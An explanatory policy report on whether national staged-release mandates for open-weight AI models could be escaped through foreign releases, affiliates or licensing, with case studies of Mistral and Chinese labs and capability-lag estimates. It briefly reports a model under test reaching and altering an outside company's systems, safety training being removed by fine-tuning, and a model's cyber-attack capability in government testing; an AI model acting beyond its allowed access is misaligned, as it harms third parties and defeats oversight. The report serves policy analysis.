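# Releasing AI models from abroad to avoid a national staged-release mandate

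## What would a staged-release mandate require, and how could a release abroad escape it?

A staged-release mandate is a law that would require AI developers to widen access to a powerful model in steps, with public release of the model's downloadable files as the last step. No country appears to have enacted one. Instead, some developers stage their releases by choice, the United States runs a voluntary programme of government testing, and a bill in the US Senate would make a short period of government access compulsory. A national mandate also faces the difficulty that model files cross borders as easily as any other files. A developer in a country with a mandate might publish from a country without one, and developers elsewhere might publish equally capable models.

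### Weights, API access and open release

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and modify the model. Instead of releasing the weights, a developer can keep them on its own servers and offer access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model over the internet and receive its answers. Whoever operates the servers can watch for misuse and cut a customer off.

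An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, whatever the licence allows people to do with them. The developer usually posts the files on a model hub, a website that stores and distributes them, such as Hugging Face or its Chinese counterpart ModelScope. The American company Thinking Machines Lab did this in July 2026 with its first model, Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Inkling's full weights were on Hugging Face at launch, while the company held back those of a lighter version, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing. It has since released the Inkling-Small weights too.

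Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because people copy the files. If the developer deletes its page or the hub removes the download, the copies on other people's disks remain. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) quotes the reporter Tony Peng as saying that published weights "are shared globally in minutes".

Safety training does not last either, because anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, a process called fine-tuning, until it complies with the harmful requests it was trained to refuse. Thinking Machines did this to its own models to see how dangerous they would be without their refusals. A developer might learn two months after launch that its model is far better at breaking into computers than the tests suggested. It could restrict the model the same day if the model were still available only through an API,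 but it could do little more than warn people if it had released the weights.

### Staged release as a voluntary practice

Staged release is an attempt to learn as much as possible before a model's weights are published. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a process that can begin with API access for a limited group, widen to monitored access for the general public, and eventually reach open weights. Before publishing the weights, the lab would add hosted fine-tuning, which it already sells as Tinker. Customers train the model on their own data while the weights stay on the lab's servers. The lab says this leaves more room for misuse than ordinary API access but less than publishing the weights.

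The early stages are mostly meant to help defenders. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, so they could prepare before the public had it. Thinking Machines would also let vetted safety researchers examine a model's internals, and use the period of monitored public access to see how people try to misuse the model while someone can still stop them.

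Two features of the proposal would complicate turning it into law. A model may never reach publication, because it stays at its current stage if the evidence is bad. The lab also has not settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, or how to measure whether the outside world is ready. A company can work with such vague criteria because it is making its own decision, but an official enforcing a rule needs something easier to check. A fixed waiting period is the obvious candidate, though a crude one.

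The lab's decision on Inkling also depended on what other developers had already released. After its staff and four outside organisations tested the models, the lab concluded that release would probably add no material risk beyond existing open-weight models, partly because models of comparable or greater strength in the dangerous domains could already be downloaded. This test is reasonable, but under a national rule built on it, each foreign release would raise the level of capability that counts as already available and so make the next domestic release easier to justify.

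Others have proposed more formal versions. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for a tiered approach to open-weight release. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* favours stricter conditions for more advanced systems, and says some weights might one day be released only to verified users for approved purposes. These proposals face organised opposition. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* criticises, among other things, researchers' calls for an enforced gap between closed and open releases, which is about as close as the current debate comes to a staging mandate. It argues that such measures disproportionately burden open developers.

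### What American law requires now

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The public may get the model well after those partners do. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of their ability to carry out cyber operations. Under section 3(c), the order does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance for publishing or releasing models.

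Sources disagree about how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts the order's description of it as voluntary and warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. MacCarthy calls the framework voluntary in name only, because any company that refuses risks export controls or some other intervention. In June, the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to one of its models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the result as a de facto licensing system.

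The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, so the question of escaping it through a release abroad hardly arises for them. People briefed at the White House on August 4 told reporters that it defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). They also said it explicitly states that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same exemption. However, officials told the companies that they might add open-weight models later, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026).

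All of this relies on the memory of people who were present. The White House showed companies the final document in August but did not let them scan or photograph it, according to a September Axios report also titled *Scoop* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the document was still unpublished that month. In early November the administration declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

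If the reports are accurate, the exemption for open models is odd because it can only depend on what a developer plans to do. Before release, nobody outside the company has the weights, so every model is still closed when it is reviewed. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta, which offered Muse Spark 1.1 through an API in July 2026 and plans to publish the weights of a later version, 1.2. During testing, version 1.1 had reached an outside company's systems and altered them. MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt version 1.2 from review because Meta plans to publish its weights. A staging mandate would reverse the framework's priorities, since it would constrain only developers who want to publish weights.

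The nearest thing to a compulsory rule is a bill, S.5061, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026). Senator Mark Warner introduced it on July 21, 2026, according to the Senate's record, and it has not become law. It would require a provider to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before introducing the model into "interstate or foreign commerce". The law firm King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* contrasts this duty with the voluntary framework under the order.

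S.5061 would not require a staged release, though. A provider could give the NSA the weights, wait three weeks and post them on Hugging Face without ever having offered an API. The enforcement clauses also fit closed models much better than open ones. A provider in breach would have seven days to give the NSA access and withdraw the model from commerce. An API operator could do both, but a company that had published its weights could not withdraw the copies other people had downloaded. The fine is at least $100,000 for each day that a model "controlled by that person" remains available, or about $18 million over six months. The bill leaves the courts to decide whether a company still controls a model after thousands of people have copied it.

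### A six-month mandate and the facts it could turn on

Suppose a national law requires the developer of a covered model, meaning any model above some capability threshold, to offer it to the public through an API for six months before publishing its weights. The developer needs no approval to publish after the six months, and the waiting period doesn't apply to a developer who never publishes weights.

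The only benefit of such a law is delay. Publication is irreversible, so a breach on the first day eliminates the full six months of delay, while a breach in the last week eliminates a week at most. Later penalties can deter other developers but cannot restore the lost time.

The law must also specify whose releases it covers, based on some fact that connects a release to the country. The five main candidates are the developer's nationality, the place of training, the place of upload, the hub's location and the users' location. Larkspur, an invented domestic company, trained its model in its home country and is about to upload the weights from its head office there to a domestic hub, where domestic users will download them. The mandate applies to Larkspur whichever fact the legislature chose. Suppose Larkspur now changes one fact at a time, in each case under a law that depends only on that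 fact.

| Fact the law turns on | What Larkspur changes | Does the mandate still apply? | How hard is the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's nationality | A foreign company publishes the model in Larkspur's place | No, unless the law also covers companies that Larkspur controls or directs | Easy if a new subsidiary is enough, hard if the business must really move |
| Place of training | Larkspur trains in a foreign data centre | No | Larkspur must plan it before training, so it cannot help with a finished model |
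| Place of upload | An engineer uploads the files while abroad | No | A plane ticket |
| Hub's location | Larkspur posts the files on a foreign hub | No | A new account |
| Users' location | Larkspur refuses downloads to visitors who appear to be at home (geoblocking) | Arguably not, though copies soon reach home users anyway | Easy to set up, and easy for users to get around |

The differences in the last column matter more than the row of "no" answers. A law that depended on the place of upload or the hub's location would be nearly useless against a developer who wanted to escape it, since the developer could change either in an afternoon. The developer's nationality and the place where the model was trained are harder to change. Under a law that covers home companies wherever they publish, Larkspur gains nothing by flying its engineer abroad or opening an account on a foreign hub.

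A legislature can also combine facts, requiring either all of them or any one of them. If the mandate applies only when a home company uploads to a home hub, Larkspur escapes by changing either the company or the hub. If any single home connection is enough, Larkspur has to cut all five. But the second version would also catch a foreign start-up whose only tie to the country was that it used a popular hub based there, or that some of the people who downloaded its model lived there.

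A broadly worded law can also be hard to enforce. A legislature can give a law extraterritorial reach, meaning that it applies to conduct outside the country's territory. But enforcement jurisdiction, the power to compel compliance, depends on having people, assets or business within reach. A law that applied to any model with users in the country would cover a foreign lab that had never sent an employee there, though the lab could probably ignore it.

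S.5061 leaves unclear which releases from abroad it would cover. It applies when a model enters "interstate or foreign commerce", and it does not define "provider". An American company that posted weights on a foreign hub would plausibly be introducing them into foreign commerce. It is less clear whether the bill would cover a foreign lab that posted weights on the same hub, from which Americans then downloaded them. Executive Order 14409 avoids this problem by relying on consent, so it does not bind anyone who does not volunteer.

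### Three different problems

Arguments that a national mandate would be futile often mix up three situations, and a remedy for one can be irrelevant to the others.

In jurisdictional arbitrage, a developer that the mandate would otherwise bind arranges its release so that the mandate does not apply. Larkspur's plane ticket is an example. The developer has staff, servers and customers at home, which give the state plenty of leverage if the law is drafted to use it. Whether the law can be drafted to cover changing corporate structures and foreign hubs is mostly a legal question.

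In foreign substitution, Larkspur obeys the law and waits, but in the second month a foreign developer whom the mandate never bound publishes a comparable model. Better rules about Larkspur would not prevent this. American officials already have this problem with Chinese open-weight models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the consultant Joseph Hoefer said of the White House framework, "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," referring to models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed to a "huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones.

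How much substitution matters depends on how far ahead Larkspur is. If its model is no better than what anyone can already download, the six-month wait gives little protection. If its model is well ahead, the wait gives some protection until a foreign open-weight model catches up. *Beyond the Binary* estimates that open-weight models need only a few months to catch up with closed systems. If that is right, a competitor not bound by the mandate could match Larkspur's model before the six months ran out.

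The remaining problem is that users at home can download weights published anywhere, whether Larkspur released them abroad to evade the mandate or a foreign lab published them lawfully. Governments can respond by imposing duties on hubs and cloud companies, blocking websites, or penalizing users for possession. Axios reported that in 2025 the Trump administration considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The AI Frontiers essay objects that some proposals in Congress would make it a crime even to download an open model.

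MacCarthy thinks that controlling intermediaries would do much to enforce a ban, because bad actors would have to get a banned model from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on the servers of a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of those. This is convincing for ordinary businesses, since few of them would build a product on illegal software, but much weaker for bad actors, because a determined group can use a foreign hub and its own hardware. MacCarthy concedes most of this, saying that the real enforcement problem lies with facilities, companies and customers outside American jurisdiction, and looks to cooperation with China to solve it.

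Even if a country could block every download within its borders, someone abroad could still use the model to attack a hospital's computers there. The block would also keep the model from domestic companies that might have used it to find and fix the weaknesses first.

### Avoidance and evasion

Whether jurisdictional arbitrage is lawful depends on the wording of the mandate. Lawful avoidance means arranging the facts so that the rule does not apply. If the mandate covers only uploads from home territory, Larkspur's engineer breaks no law by uploading from a hotel abroad, even if the motive is obvious. Unlawful evasion means breaking a rule that does apply and hiding the breach or hoping it will go unpunished. If the mandate covers home companies wherever they upload, Larkspur would be in breach if the engineer made the same upload, or if an executive arranged for the weights to "leak".

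A state has to change the law to stop avoidance, for example by extending it to anyone who causes a publication as well as the person who uploads the files, whereas to stop evasion it has to investigate and punish violations. A foreign lab that publishes a substitute is neither avoiding nor evading the rule, because the rule never applied to it. A user in the regulating state who downloads the substitute does nothing unlawful unless another law forbids the download.

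Some cases would be hard to classify. Suppose Larkspur licenses its weights to an independent foreign company in what looks like an ordinary commercial deal, and that company publishes them two weeks later. If the mandate forbids causing publication, whether Larkspur violated it depends on what Larkspur knew and intended. The home state can demand Larkspur's contracts and emails, but it may have no way to obtain the foreign company's.

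## What do the French and Chinese open-weight releases show?

Larkspur is invented, but French and Chinese companies have already published powerful open-weight models that an American mandate would have struggled to reach. These releases are much better described as foreign substitution than as arbitrage, in which developers publish from wherever the rules are loosest. The companies published from home, under their own countries' laws, and had no need to move anything.

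### Mistral

In September 2023 the Paris company Mistral published its first model, Mistral 7B, by posting a magnet link on Twitter. A magnet link lets file-sharing software download a file from other people's copies, so deleting a web page can't stop the downloads. The model had about seven billion parameters and came under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence. The EU's AI Act was still a draft, and Mistral also put the files on Hugging Face, so the link looks more like showmanship than an attempt to escape a regulator.

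Mistral was more cautious with Large 4, a one-trillion-parameter model trained in its own European data centres. It opened a public preview through its API on October 6, 2026, and said it would spend the rest of the month testing the model with cybersecurity specialists, vetted partners and state authorities, who would get a version with less moderation and stronger cyber capabilities. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, gave October 27 as the planned release date for the weights and expected them to carry Mistral's own licence. The previous flagship was released under Apache 2.0, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported that the weights were on Hugging Face by October 29.

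Mistral voluntarily staged its release, publishing the weights about three weeks after it opened API access. It kept training the model in the meantime, so the version the public downloaded was different from the one in the preview. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding work in a command-line terminal, rose from 28% to 41%. A law with a fixed waiting period would have to specify whether further training restarts that period. If it does, a developer who keeps improving a model may never finish waiting, but otherwise a developer could preview a weak version and publish a strong one.

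Mistral was publishing from a country with AI rules. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, list documentation duties that have applied to new general-purpose models in the EU since August 2025, as well as risk assessment and adversarial testing duties for the riskiest ones. None of these duties sets an order or a minimum interval for releasing a model. Mistral advertises its location, offering customers a deployment that it runs entirely under European law.

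### DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot

DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, in January 2025. It put the weights on Hugging Face under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. According to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), the release helped cause the chipmaker Nvidia's one-day loss of market value, the largest in American stock market history.

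R1 also changed what other Chinese companies did. Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, had kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, quote its product director, Li Zixuan, as saying that R1's success changed the minds of the company's leaders. Li added that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API". This commercial motive would exist whatever the release rules were.

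Z.ai's GLM-5.2 release looks most like a response to an American rule. On the evening of June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and that the timing was no coincidence.

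Willison (2026) reports in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that Z.ai opened the model to subscribers of its coding plan on June 13 but did not publish the weights until June 16, under an MIT licence. The model has 753 billion parameters, and the weights take up 1.51 terabytes. DataNorth's *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.2* lists official copies on both Hugging Face and ModelScope. Z.ai obviously did not train a model of that size overnight, but it may well have chosen when to release it. Z.ai promises "no regional limits" in the model's documentation, which SemiAnalysis quotes.

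GLM-5.2 was also weaker than the models Anthropic had withdrawn. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated it in July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, but only about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December. A customer who lost access to Fable 5 on June 12 could download a substitute within days, but it was noticeably worse.

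Moonshot, also in Beijing, announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and published the weights on Hugging Face on July 27. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly four times as many as GLM-5.2, and its licence is more restrictive than GLM-5.2's. According to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), a company that sells hosted access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once it and its affiliates together exceed $20 million in revenue in twelve months.

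The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined Kimi K3 in the eleven days between its announcement and the publication of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on July 23, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Moonshot published the weights four days after the assessment came out. The short API stage had produced the kind of evidence that staged release is supposed to produce, but neither government had the authority to delay publication in response.

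Z.ai released its model's weights 3 days after first access, Moonshot after 11 days and Mistral after 23. Mistral's interval, the longest of the three, is about an eighth of the six months in the hypothetical mandate.

Chinese developers work under rules too. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that every AI service for the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it launches, and that more than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025. The process does not require any interval between API access and the release of weights. Cheung and Wang describe proposals for stricter tiers, under which developers would keep the most sensitive models closed or open them only in a limited way. In August 2026 these were still ideas among scholars and in state media, though the Commerce Ministry had already discussed limits with leading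 companies. In October, Beijing proposed export controls on a list of AI technologies. Officials had shown no sign of wanting Kimi K3 held back, and two days after its announcement the Beijing municipal government was promoting it in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026).

### Why these releases are not arbitrage

Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot had no staged-release rule to avoid at home, and they did not route their releases through another country or company, so none of their releases is a documented case of moving a release to avoid a law.

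This is weak evidence about how Larkspur would behave, because developers have so far had no staging mandate to avoid, and a company that did move a release to avoid a rule might not disclose it. The French and Chinese releases show that capable models will keep appearing from places a national mandate does not cover, but they provide almost no evidence about whether developers subject to the mandate would leave.

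The best argument for the arbitrage reading is that some Chinese legal scholars have noticed how little American law restricts published weights. Cheung and Wang cite an article by Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, who argue that uploading weights to a platform like Hugging Face counts as publication under American rules, so Chinese models can spread worldwide without obstruction. But American developers can use the same gap, and a company trying to avoid American law would be unlikely to post its flagship model on an American hub, as all three Chinese labs did. Using an American hub gives the United States some leverage over these releases, although Z.ai's official copy on ModelScope would remain available if Hugging Face removed its copy.

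In June, customers did consider jurisdiction when choosing a model. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that a Japanese lab, Sakana, marketed its Fugu Ultra model as free of export-control risk, and that the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate. A staging mandate would probably drive away fewer customers than the June order did, since API access would continue during the waiting period. The most likely to leave are customers who need the weights on their own machines, such as a ministry with classified data or a security team whose requests hosted models refuse.

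### How far open models trail closed ones

The usual estimate of how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models is the time between its release and the earliest date on which any closed model reached the same score, as defined in yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026). On the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as a version of GPT that was 3.4 months older. The best closed model at the time, Fable 5, already scored 60, so an open model can be only a few months behind by this measure and still be much less capable than the best closed model.

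The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one capability index, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. The gap on the index was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds newer figures for particular skills, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate by the UK institute for cyber capabilities.

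CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On its scale, a 400-point advantage multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points stronger should solve it about 91% of the time.

| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
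| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2, Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open models since January, general index | 4 on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 |
| Semafor, on the UK institute | August 2026 | Best open models, cyber | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open models, furniture assembly from photos | About 7 |
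| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine benchmarks | About 8 |

Much of the spread in the estimates probably comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to a public test, sometimes without meaning to, and a test can't separate strong models when they all score above 90%. The longer estimates rely more on private or harder tests, so they are somewhat more believable as measures of general ability.

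How far Kimi K3 lags behind the strongest models depends heavily on the test. Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that it had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding on Arena, an evaluation platform. Since GPT-5.6 Sol was a week old, that result would mean no lag at all if taken at face value. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 warns against reading such results that way, and the government tests support the warning. In 41 exercises in attacking a browser component, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, the most serious outcome. The strongest models did so in 20 on average. The browser result is more relevant to a mandate meant to delay dangerous capabilities.

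Some Chinese developers think the gap is larger. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. His estimate is about the resources for building future models, so it is consistent with a lag of a few months between models already on the market.

The table measures each lag from models' release dates. Closed labs often have stronger unreleased models, so a lag measured from the end of training would be longer. But the figures may overstate the lag that matters for misuse. CAISI tested closed models' capabilities with their system-level safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. Mistral reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero on one test of reproducing and patching software flaws because they refuse the task. An attacker who can't get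 past those refusals may get more help from a weaker model that doesn't refuse.

If the true lag is between four and eight months, a six-month wait for a model at the closed frontier would delay public access to equivalent weights by four to six months. This assumes a domestic developer wants to publish a model that good.

### American open-weight models

So far, American developers have mostly published weaker open-weight models. In December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues counted 22 releases from five Chinese labs that ranked above the best American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on a leaderboard based on users' votes. The French company Mistral was the only developer outside China with a model in the top group.

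Newer American models had not closed the gap by October 2026. When Mistral published Large 4's weights, it reported that the model scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 40% for GLM-5.3, 21% for Kimi K3, 6% for Muse Spark Open, and 3% for Beam, from the American start-up Reflection AI. Mistral had reason to choose flattering benchmarks, and American models do better on other tests. Franzen reports 44% for Beam and 61% for GLM-5.3 on another software engineering benchmark, and adds that the rankings there depend on how each model is set up. Mistral's own chart of Artificial Analysis' cyber index shows Beam at 34%, close to GLM-5.3 at 36% but well behind DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at 57%.

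The weakness of American open-weight models undercuts the current case for a national mandate. An American law that delayed Beam by six months would hold back a model that scores below ones anyone can already download from a Chinese company, and would give foreign developers six more months without an American competitor. The case would be much stronger if a company decided to release the weights of a model as capable as the best closed ones. A sensible threshold would have to rise with the best available open-weight models, so that it covered such a release without delaying weaker models.

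### How widely people use the Chinese models

Foreign substitution has practical consequences only if people use the substitutes, and downloads are the simplest evidence of use. Meinhardt and colleagues found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers. In September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models there. But download counts are a poor measure of use, because an automated system may fetch the same files every day, while a bank may download them once and serve thousands of employees from its own copy.

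Derivative models, which other people make by modifying a published one, are a sign of more serious interest. Meinhardt and colleagues report that 63% of new derivatives on Hugging Face in September 2025 were built on Chinese models, and Cheung and Wang count more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen. These counts include experiments that nobody used and omit modified versions that companies kept private.

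Traffic is a closer measure of actual use. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models processed under 2% of the text in late 2024 and about 61% of the text among the top models in 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. But OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices and switch easily. Its figures also omit customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and people who run Chinese models on their own hardware. Counting the first group would lower the Chinese share, and counting the second would raise it.

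American companies also use Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen, which he called good, fast and cheap. Airbnb also used other companies' models, and his remark is not enough to determine how much of the work Qwen did.

Governments have adopted them as well. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen. Sharma (2026) notes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Southeast Asia's main regional models mix American and Chinese foundations to avoid depending on either country. Sharma also argues that companies release weights partly to sell other products. Alibaba uses Qwen to bring customers to its cloud business, and Moonshot's API revenue has reportedly tripled since it released Kimi K3. If Sharma is right, Chinese companies have a reason to keep releasing weights regardless of what the United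 States decides about its own developers, although Beijing could still stop them.

None of these adoption figures separates the largest models, which a mandate would target, from small ones that run on a laptop. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest weights changes little for security, because most people lack the computing power to run them at a dangerous scale. That is true of most individuals, but many organisations can get the hardware. Mistral's compressed version of Large 4 runs on four of Nvidia's data-centre chips, and seven companies were already selling access to Kimi K3 through OpenRouter on the day Moonshot published the weights.

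## Could a developer release through a foreign affiliate?

Unlike Mistral and the Chinese labs, Larkspur would be subject to a staged-release rule at home. The cheapest way to avoid it would be to release through a foreign subsidiary, which most large developers already have, but a well-drafted law could easily cover that. Licensing the weights to an independent foreign company would be harder to regulate. Moving the whole company abroad would be even harder to prevent, but it is by far the most expensive option.

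### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What changes | What stays | Drafting that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign subsidiary publishes weights that Larkspur trained | Publisher's nationality, place of upload | Place of training, Larkspur's control, its assets at home | A duty on Larkspur to stop companies it controls from publishing early |
| The subsidiary trains the model and publishes it | The same, plus place of training | Larkspur's control, its money and usually its know-how | The same duty, worded so that the place of training doesn't matter |
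| An independent foreign firm publishes under licence | Publisher's nationality, place of upload, control over the release | Place of training, Larkspur's contract with the firm | Liability for causing a release, and compulsory terms in licences |
| The whole company relocates | Nationality, place of upload, place of future training | Where it trained its existing models, customers at home, any staff who stay | A rule that a model trained at home stays covered after its owner leaves |

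A law that forbids "a domestic company" to publish early would not cover a release by a foreign subsidiary, which is legally a separate company. The legislature could extend the ban to the subsidiary, but the subsidiary's only office and bank account may be abroad, where the home courts can't collect a fine. A better law would require the parent company, Larkspur, not to publish a covered model early and to ensure that no company it controls does so. The state could then fine Larkspur at home, whoever uploaded the files. The weights also have to leave the country to reach the subsidiary, so the government might require a licence for that transfer.

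If the subsidiary trains the model itself, no finished weights leave the country. The parent's duty still applies, since it depends on control, but Larkspur's shareholders could avoid it by reorganising the group. They could set up a foreign holding company with Larkspur and a new foreign lab as subsidiaries. Larkspur would control neither the holding company nor the lab, so it could not stop the lab from publishing.

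To cover releases through a foreign affiliate, the law would have to reach Larkspur's parent and sister companies as well as its subsidiaries, and base fines on the whole group's revenue. But a rule that broad would also cover a foreign lab whose only domestic affiliate is a ten-person sales office. A sensible limit would be to cover an affiliate's model only if the domestic company contributed substantially to it, for example with research staff, code, computing power or money.

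A test based on ownership wouldn't cover licensing, because Larkspur owns no part of the licensee. The toughest response is strict liability, under which Larkspur pays if anyone publishes early from a copy it supplied, regardless of what it knew or intended. Larkspur would then choose its customers carefully, but it might also refuse to supply weights to a hospital or ministry that needs to run them on its own machines.

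A milder version would require every licence to forbid early publication, and would presume that Larkspur caused any early release unless it could show otherwise. China has used a similar approach for rare earths. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* describes a requirement that foreign exporters of certain materials give each buyer a compliance statement, so that the obligations pass down the supply chain with the goods. The weakness of contract terms for model weights is that Larkspur is the party entitled to sue a licensee that breaks them, and it may have wanted early publication all along. The statute would therefore have to penalise Larkspur for failing to enforce the contract.

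If the whole company relocates, the state can still cover its existing models by attaching the duty to each model when it is trained. The six-month requirement would then still apply to Larkspur after it moved its headquarters, though the state could collect a fine only from the assets Larkspur left behind. Any models Larkspur trains after the move are foreign models, and they raise the problem of foreign substitution.

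### Ownership tests and the 50% rules

A duty on the controlling company needs a definition of control, and ownership is the easiest thing to measure. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department adopted an ownership test for its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with American goods and technology. Until then, restrictions on a listed company did not cover a "legally distinct" subsidiary unless the department listed the subsidiary too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) explains that listed companies could create new foreign companies faster than officials could add them to the list. A staging mandate that named each subsidiary it covered would have the same weakness.

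Under the new rule, the restrictions automatically extend to any foreign company in which listed companies together own at least 50%, directly or indirectly. In the bureau's example, Company A and Company B are both listed, and they own 35% and 15% of Company C. Their stakes add up to 50%, so the restrictions apply to C. The licence terms for A are stricter than those for B, and C gets the stricter terms. The restrictions also apply to Company D, because C owns 50% of it.

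The test applies to each ownership link separately and does not multiply the stakes. A and B together own half of C, which owns half of D, so their combined economic interest in D is 25%, yet the rule covers D. If A instead owned all of C, and C owned 49% of D, A's interest in D would be 49%, but the rule would not automatically cover D. Larkspur could use this gap by holding 49% of a foreign publisher and finding friendly investors for the rest.

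The bureau partly anticipated this. It treats a significant minority stake or an overlapping board as a red flag that exporters must investigate, and it can still list by name a company that falls below the threshold. An exporter who can't establish who owns a customer must resolve the question, get a licence or find an exception before shipping. Liability is strict, so an exporter who makes an honest mistake about ownership is still liable.

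A staging mandate could use the 50% threshold, but it should be careful about adding owners' stakes together. The Entity List restricts what exporters may ship, so it doesn't need C's cooperation. A staging mandate requires someone to hold back a release, and A, with 35% of C, and B, with 15%, may each be unable to stop C from publishing. Adding up every domestic stake could also catch an independent foreign lab merely because domestic pension funds and venture investors owned half of it.

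A better definition of control would be based on who can appoint most of the affiliate's board, veto a release or cut off the computing power the affiliate depends on. Owning 50% could then create a presumption of control, which the company could rebut.

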